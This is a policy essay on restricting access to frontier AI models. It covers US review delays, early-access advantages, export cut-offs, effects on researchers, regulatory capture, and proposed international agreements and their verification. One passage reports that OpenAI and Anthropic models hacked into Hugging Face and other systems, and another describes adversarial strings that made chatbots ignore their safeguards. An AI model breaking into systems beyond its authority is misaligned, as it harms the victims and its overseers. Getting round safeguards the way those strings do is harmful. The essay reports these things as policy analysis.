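If a developer is five and a half months ahead of open-weight models, a full 30-day review under the US executive order would use up about 18% of its lead. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the total delay can be longer, because general release usually follows a further period with trusted partners. Nearly two more weeks with selected customers, as in OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6, would bring the loss to about 26%. Officials first planned a 90-day review, which would have used up more than half the lead. According to the R Street Institute, the president dropped that plan after industry leaders argued that it would slow American AI relative to China.

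A large developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits, but a start-up with a single product may have no other income. However, the US review seems likely to delay the leaders most, because companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If so, the delay gives smaller rivals a little time to catch up.

Knowledge of the rules was less evenly spread. Officials showed the framework to selected companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) found that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions. Both accounts can be right if officials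 invited only a few small companies.

More than two dozen organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president in September to publish the text of the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that sharing the text only with the largest companies could entrench them and make regulatory capture easier. Semafor, a news outlet, reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

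The harm to open-source developers is less obvious than the letter suggests, because the framework reportedly covers only closed models. But according to Axios, the exemption protects open models "once they've been released", so officials could still ask for something earlier. The framework also doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art", so a growing company with a closed model can't tell when it will qualify for review, while a large developer can ask the officials it already meets. Companies with a Washington office will also find it easier to be on good terms with the government. The framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", according to one person familiar with the discussions quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

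### Early access as a commercial advantage

Nearly half of the organisations that OpenAI named in April 2026 were banks or investment firms. A bank that gets a hacking model early can repair its systems before its rivals can, and can tell customers that it has done so. If the model is general-purpose, like GPT-5.6 Sol, the bank can presumably also use it to write software or analyse markets.

Security companies have even more to gain from approval, because OpenAI lets approved partners use its restricted models on behalf of clients. Firms without approval have to compete for the same clients with weaker tools, so an approved firm can use its approval to attract clients. This gives security companies a strong reason to seek approval even if they have little software of their own to defend.

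The commercial advantage of early access depends on how long it lasts. A lead of less than two weeks is unlikely to win many customers, but some members of Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview for half a year by October. Mosk's study of Glasswing measured flaws, not sales, so it can't show whether members took business from rivals. Members also had to use the model for security work, which limits the commercial advantage as long as Anthropic enforces the rule.

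### Lost sales abroad

In June 2026, the order against Anthropic cut off companies outside the United States regardless of their security record. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, argued in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) that export controls always encourage people to develop other suppliers. He expected customers to assume that the government would treat future models from OpenAI and Google as security risks too, and to worry about suddenly losing access to them. He called this "a big advantage to open models", because nobody can switch off a model that a customer has downloaded. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so abrupt American restrictions could help China even if they aren't aimed at it.

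French President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models that someone could turn off overnight, according to DW. The order also contradicted the administration's trade policy, which had been promoting exports of American AI, as Kerry (2026) points out in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*.

In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. By 2026 they accounted for about 61% of usage among its top models, according to Lawfare. This shows that customers are willing to switch, but not that restrictions made them switch. The rise took more than a year, whereas the June order lasted 18 days, and the Chinese models are also much cheaper. OpenRouter users can easily change models from one request to the next, so they probably switch more readily than a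 company with a long contract.

China also has limits as a supplier. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some purposes, but that no other country was close to the United States in data centres or chip production (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). This gap matters less to foreign customers who can run open-weight models on their own chips than to those who want an online service. Beijing is also reportedly considering tighter controls on exports of its own best models (Jamison, *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, 2026). If it goes ahead, Chinese suppliers will have the same problem of trust as American ones.

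Chip sales involve a similar choice between revenue and keeping a lead. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper from the research firm Rhodium Group, compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies under two policies.

| US policy | US advantage in 2030 if China's chip industry grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent chips from large US cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
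| Enforce strict controls on chips and rentals | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls give the United States a bigger lead in both columns. But critics say the controls push China to build its own chips faster. If strict controls caused fast growth in China's chip industry and looser ones would have kept it slow, the United States would have five times as much computing power as China either way, and would have given up the revenue without gaining a bigger lead. The forecast can't settle this, because it assumes growth rates for China's chip industry that don't depend on the controls.

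### What researchers lose

Universities can't afford to train frontier models, so they depend on models that others provide. Most academic work can use open-weight models that are a few months old. Restricting access does the most harm to research on the newest abilities, including research on whether they are safe.

Some safety research also requires access to a model's weights. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to calculate strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safeguards. Many of the same strings worked on closed models, including OpenAI's, which alerted developers to a weakness their models shared. Calculating the strings would have been much harder for researchers who could only send questions to a closed model.

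A researcher who uses a closed model also depends on the developer to keep it available. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, an early coding model that about 100 academic papers had used. Nobody could have repeated the experiments in those papers without access to the model, and OpenAI kept it available to researchers after they complained.

Commey notes that controlled access can also reveal users' prompts and the model's answers to the provider. This helps a developer catch attackers, but it also lets the developer watch anyone looking for faults in its product. The developer can close that person's account, and it often decides which researchers get access at all. Even a fair developer might prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it.

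Nationality rules are particularly damaging because more than half of the computer science doctorates awarded by US universities go to students on temporary visas, and an order like the one against Anthropic would bar all of these students from using a model. The government's 30-day review can also affect a developer's own researchers. Axios reports that the framework limits employees' access to a model during the review and requires detailed logs. That makes theft harder, but it could also leave safety staff less time to study the model before release.

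Nobody has yet measured how much these restrictions have slowed AI research. The American rules on dangerous germs may have more than tripled the cost of anthrax research per paper, but they required laboratories to build secure rooms. Vetting researchers who use an online model should cost much less, because they need only an account and a computer. If a government also prohibited open-weight models, researchers would lose their main alternative, and the burden on research would be far greater.

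### Power over who gets access

Restricting a model gives its developer power over customers, and gives officials power over the developer. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, worry that decisions about access are moving from open politics into national security, where fewer people can question them.

The order against Anthropic shows how few officials need to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that letters like this one don't necessarily go through the discussions between departments that a normal licence requires, according to S&P Global. In October 2026 Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He also ruled out Anthropic's return as a Pentagon supplier. Officials could use the same power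 against a company that annoyed them for reasons unrelated to dangerous models, though Michael may have had only such models in mind.

The opposite danger is regulatory capture, in which companies use the government against their rivals. Anthropic opposes a general ban on open-weight models but wants rules against distillation by Chinese companies. Just Security argues that this approach would in effect allow open models from companies like Mistral and Nvidia while shutting out Chinese ones, which are among Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Just Security would prefer safety tests for all capable models. That would treat companies more equally, but it wouldn't address complaints that a model was trained on answers stolen from another company's model.

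A company may be acting in good faith when it supports a rule that helps it. Anthropic also supports a lower compute threshold for large developers, which one of its founders expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. The better test is whether officials would have chosen the same rule without the company's advice, but this is hard to judge when they don't publish the rule or their reasons.

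Cooperation between leading developers has also raised competition concerns. AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over a public agreement to slow development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so that they could coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration called the request "moat-digging". A slowdown among the leaders would normally help smaller companies catch up, so it would protect the leaders only if something else, such as a strict licence, also held the smaller companies back.

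The most serious worry is about models that outsiders never get to use. If only a developer and a few agencies had the strongest systems, they could find flaws in everyone else's software, automate research and study their opponents. Elections, courts and a free press limit power partly because governments and companies depend on the cooperation of many people. Capable AI agents could do some of those people's work, so fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

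### Why open release doesn't solve the problem

Publishing every model would spread control over access more widely, but it would give criminals and hostile governments the same tools, and nobody could take them back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that wide access to weaker systems does not justify letting anyone download the most capable ones. It proposes offering those through online services or agreements that identify users, log what they do and allow access to be withdrawn, so that each use can be traced to someone accountable for it.

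Open release also wouldn't make people equally powerful. A company with 30,000 chips can run thousands of copies of a public model, while a small business can perhaps afford to run one. But open release does stop a developer from deciding who may use the model at all, which is the power critics of restriction fear most.

But the logs that MAIAM proposes record what customers do, and developers can be a source of danger too. OpenAI confirmed that in July 2026 its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models, according to Forlini. Outsiders must be able to inspect what developers do with their own systems, because otherwise a restriction leaves the most powerful users with the least supervision.

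### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to publish the rules, which the government could do while keeping its hacking tests secret. In September 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under freedom-of-information law to obtain the US framework, according to Gold.

Exempting small companies would remove most of the fixed cost, but a small company can still train a dangerous model. It would be better to keep the basic security and testing duties for any dangerous model and base the payments on company size. If officials ran the tests and charged 0.03% of revenue, the developer earning $68 billion would pay about $20 million and the one earning $50 million would pay $15,000. The charge would rise gradually with revenue, so no company would have a reason to stay just below a cut-off. Small developers would still need help with security, which is harder to scale down because a spy agency would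 attack a small company with as much skill as a large one.

A law could reserve some places for researchers on each access list and protect people who test models in good faith from losing their accounts. An independent body should choose the researchers, so that a developer can't leave out its critics. Researchers who need a model's weights could work at a secure site run by the developer or the government. This would be slower and less convenient than downloading the model, but it would not create extra copies that someone could steal.

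Equal-terms duties would address the advantage that approved customers get over their rivals. They would require a developer to offer a restricted model at the same time and price to every organisation that met its published criteria, and would ban exclusive deals. This works when thousands of organisations can be approved, but not when only 20 can and the developer has to turn away qualified applicants. In that case, the developer could give priority to organisations whose repairs protect the most people, and limit them to defensive work. A bank could then use the model to search its systems for flaws, but not to gain a trading advantage over other banks.

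Early access should also have a time limit. With the baseline values in Commey's formula, selected defenders have about a 40% chance of finishing their work in time with a three-month head start, nearly 60% with six months and about 70% with a year. The second six months adds much less security than the first, but the approved companies keep their commercial advantage for the whole year. Six months is a reasonable maximum on these figures, though the values are only illustrative.

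The restriction should end sooner if an equally capable open-weight model appears. Under this rule, once anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, Anthropic would have had to open Mythos 5 to more customers or explain why the restriction was still needed.

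## Agreements between states and the position of those left out

No American rule could have made Moonshot, a Chinese company, hold back Kimi K3.1 Pro. One country's restriction can keep working after foreign developers catch up only if other governments adopt it too. The main proposals differ in whether they would persuade those governments with trade, chips or a shared fear of more powerful AI.

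### Certifying a country's regulator

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to adopt agreed minimum rules and show that it could enforce them. In the paper's example, the country would license models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train large models, and data centres with more than 1,000 AI chips.

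Aviation works in a similar way. A United Nations agency audits each country's oversight of its airlines and publishes the results, and the US regulator can ban a country's airlines if that oversight falls short. Under the proposal, certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. The organisation could make these bans a condition of certification. Punishment would then be automatic, whereas most treaties depend on governments being willing to punish violators.

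Countries that sell AI products would join to keep their customers. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to inspect their companies, to save the cost of building a regulator. Each leading country would inspect its own developers, so foreign inspectors would not learn how the best models are made. The rules might still reveal some secrets, because setting a good compute threshold requires some knowledge of how efficient the newest training methods are.

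The scheme's main weakness is that violations are hard to detect. An airport can turn away a plane, but a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. The scheme also excludes military AI and depends on the largest markets staying in. Trager and colleagues warn that the version with automatic bans could collapse if a few of them left. They also point out that the great powers agree on keeping nuclear weapons from other states but want different things from AI regulation.

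### Chips in return for inspection

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement offers a more tangible reward. A country could import the newest AI chips in large numbers only if an international agency found that the country met its safety and security standards. The scheme would begin with a registry that gave every chip an identity number, and reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start it. The scheme would then add on-chip security features and supplier audits. Members would begin withholding chips from non-member countries only after these steps.

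The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the key steps in making these chips, so these five governments could start the agreement. Belfield expects them to take part because they worry about dangerous models and don't want a lightly regulated "compute haven" to undercut their own companies. Other countries would join to get access to the chips.

Inspectors would check whether companies had kept their safety commitments. They would visit only the largest data centres, where they might pick racks at random and look for tampering with the monitoring equipment. A country that broke the rules would get no new chips until it complied. It would keep its existing chips, but they would soon be out of date. This system would take a long time to set up, since the International Atomic Energy Agency took 13 years to agree its model for inspections.

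The agreement would not cover every supplier. Belfield thought China would probably stay out, because of its hostile relations with the United States, its objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. In 2024 he judged that China was years, if not decades, from making such chips independently. Huawei, which already supplies DeepSeek, could eventually sell chips to countries that wanted to avoid inspection. The agreement also would not restrict model weights that are already public.

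### A cap on training and limits on research

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which nobody could train a new frontier model. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth the size of the largest recent runs, and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could still use existing models.

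Owners would have to move any group of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, into a monitored data centre. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 16 chips would need

10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^9 / 10 seconds,

or about five years, to reach the banned level. Better methods would shorten that, which is why the draft also restricts research. In 90 days, 16 chips perform about a twentieth of the banned amount. If methods improved threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, a hidden group of 16 could match today's 10^24 run in 90 days after a little under three years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take about 20 months.

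The United States and China would lead the agreement. Both would have to believe that superintelligent AI threatened them no matter who built it. Other countries would join under US and Chinese influence, or in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips, and officials would interview researchers. A violator would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then possibly action to disrupt its project.

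The draft doesn't offer either power a reward that it values enough today. The United States would give up its lead, and both would forgo better AI, in return for protection from a danger that their leaders don't yet take seriously enough. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist and suggest starting with exchanges of information. They also estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so neither country has much reason to stop alone.

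### What inspectors could find

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help one government trust that another was obeying limits on research. Some are ready to use, including interviews with researchers, ordinary intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. The US financial regulator's whistleblower programme pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, which makes it easier to know whom to interview.

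Known companies would be the easiest to monitor. An AI system could read their code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would need to know that a company had submitted all its code and hadn't tricked the system. Inspectors could also check training runs in monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods, so that a secret laboratory couldn't use those sites to scale up its discoveries. Methods for verifying what chips are doing also need more work.

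Small experiments are much harder to detect. Scher cites an analysis of the methods behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the methods took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. He knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. But larger experiments are easier to detect, and many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one.

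The hardest problem is a secret data centre. It would get worse if AI systems could do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need few experts who might inform on it. Scher guesses that making such research a crime would cut the effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The figure is speculative, but a treaty could slow progress a good deal without catching everyone. Scher acknowledges that governments could also misuse these tools to watch their critics or suppress legitimate research.

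### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Scher's colleague Barnett (2026) describes 15 developments that would make it harder for governments to restrain AI later. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training such a model could also be almost impossible to reverse, even if it is kept private, because it leaves copies of the weights on many chips and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. By contrast, he thinks a government's refusal to accept inspections is reversible.

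Some of these developments are under way. Chips are spreading through legal sales and smuggling, researchers are publishing ways to train models across many small sites, and companies are trying to automate AI research. Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return and concludes that governments should act early. This is a good argument for cheap steps, such as tracking chips and making developers report new abilities. It is weaker for expensive ones, because the same uncertainty means governments could pay for them long before they were needed.

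Barnett also wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and offer them remote access instead. That would make chips easier to track, but it would also leave many countries dependent on foreign services, months after the United States showed how abruptly it could cut off such a service.

### What countries without a frontier developer can build

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey conclude that no country except the United States and China is credibly on course to build frontier models independently. Those two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs 3 to 5 billion dollars and needs as much as 180 megawatts of electricity, and its owner must continually reinvest to keep up. Experienced researchers are also scarce.

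Countries can much more easily afford to run and adapt models that others have trained.

| What a country could pay for | Rough cost | Problem it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres at home that run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing a foreign service |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under 10 million dollars each | Neglect by foreign companies |
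| People who can test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge a model |

A state can spend heavily on AI and still depend on others. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about 148 billion dollars into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips and has accepted limits on its cooperation with China. The European Union will have to import the chips for the four or five sites it plans. Each site would have about 100,000 chips, so together they would have fewer than Colossus 2, which has about 550,000.

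Britain has strong researchers and a respected testing institute, but its best-known AI developer, DeepMind, belongs to Google's parent company. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Public computing on this scale is enough to test models and run them for public services, but not to train replacements for American models.

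### Living with the risk of another cut-off

The June 2026 order cut off British users along with everyone else. President Macron gave the bluntest European response, refusing to buy models that someone could turn off overnight. The largest British and EU programmes began before the order, but it made them easier to defend. A group of British companies is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, with release planned for late 2026.

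Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to encourage organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. They want security-critical services to practise switching to it. The model should run on local machines, because a foreign government could block a hosting service as easily as a closed model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3. At $30,000 each, these would cost about $2 million, which most governments could afford. But under Scher and colleagues' draft, 64 H100s would be four times the limit for an unmonitored site, so a country's emergency reserve would be open to inspection.

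A stored model keeps working but becomes outdated. It can still sort through security logs and help decide which patches to install first, but it may miss flaws that an attacker with a newer model finds. A newer replacement may not be available. In July 2026, after reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models, an association representing 179 founders and companies urged it to keep them available to American developers. The Chinese government could also stop its companies from publishing new ones.

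### Guaranteed access for allies

A guarantee of access would cost allies far less than trying to match frontier models, and would give them better models than they could build. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies ask for published criteria, consultation before any restriction, exemptions and remedies. Some allies have leverage because of their chip industries, as the Netherlands has ASML and Taiwan has TSMC. American developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

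It is hard to make the promise believable. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington, and a president who feared an imminent attack might break any agreement. Compensation would make breaking it more expensive but would not restore the service. A promise to allies would also have been hard to keep in June, because Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

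A guarantee of continued access would be easier to keep if it covered only essential services. Allied governments could name their cyber agencies, power companies and hospitals in advance, and the developer could verify them and keep serving them during a wider restriction. Storing encrypted weights in an allied country would make the guarantee more credible, but it would give thieves another place to steal them from. For most allies, the best arrangement is therefore guaranteed access for essential services, with open-weight models in reserve for everyone else.

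Countries outside the alliance would gain nothing from a guarantee for allies. They might have to accept political conditions for access, as the United Arab Emirates did, or rely on Chinese models. The guarantee would also bring back some of the ranking of countries that made the Framework for AI Diffusion unpopular.

### What the United States and China might accept

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military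 AI* (2026) reports that in November the two leaders agreed that people should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but that neither side explained how this would work.

None of this limits who may train or hold a model. The United States is unlikely to accept a cap that would end its lead, and China has little reason to admit inspectors while American chip controls remain in place. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. But those two governments feared each other's weapons, and the American and Chinese governments have not shown comparable fear of AI.

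A more realistic agreement would cover only the publication of weights. Each government could make its developers wait, perhaps six months, before publishing a model that showed dangerous abilities in an agreed test. Trager and colleagues note that the great powers share an interest in keeping such abilities from small groups. Governments would not need to inspect each other's laboratories to spot a breach, because everyone can see when weights are published. By then, however, nobody could recall them.

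China would give up more, since its companies publish the strongest open-weight models and use them to win foreign customers. The United States could warn Chinese software companies early about flaws that its restricted models find, to help them use the delay to fix those flaws. Countries that rely on open-weight models would also have to wait for better ones, so both governments would need to give those countries' defenders access in the meantime.
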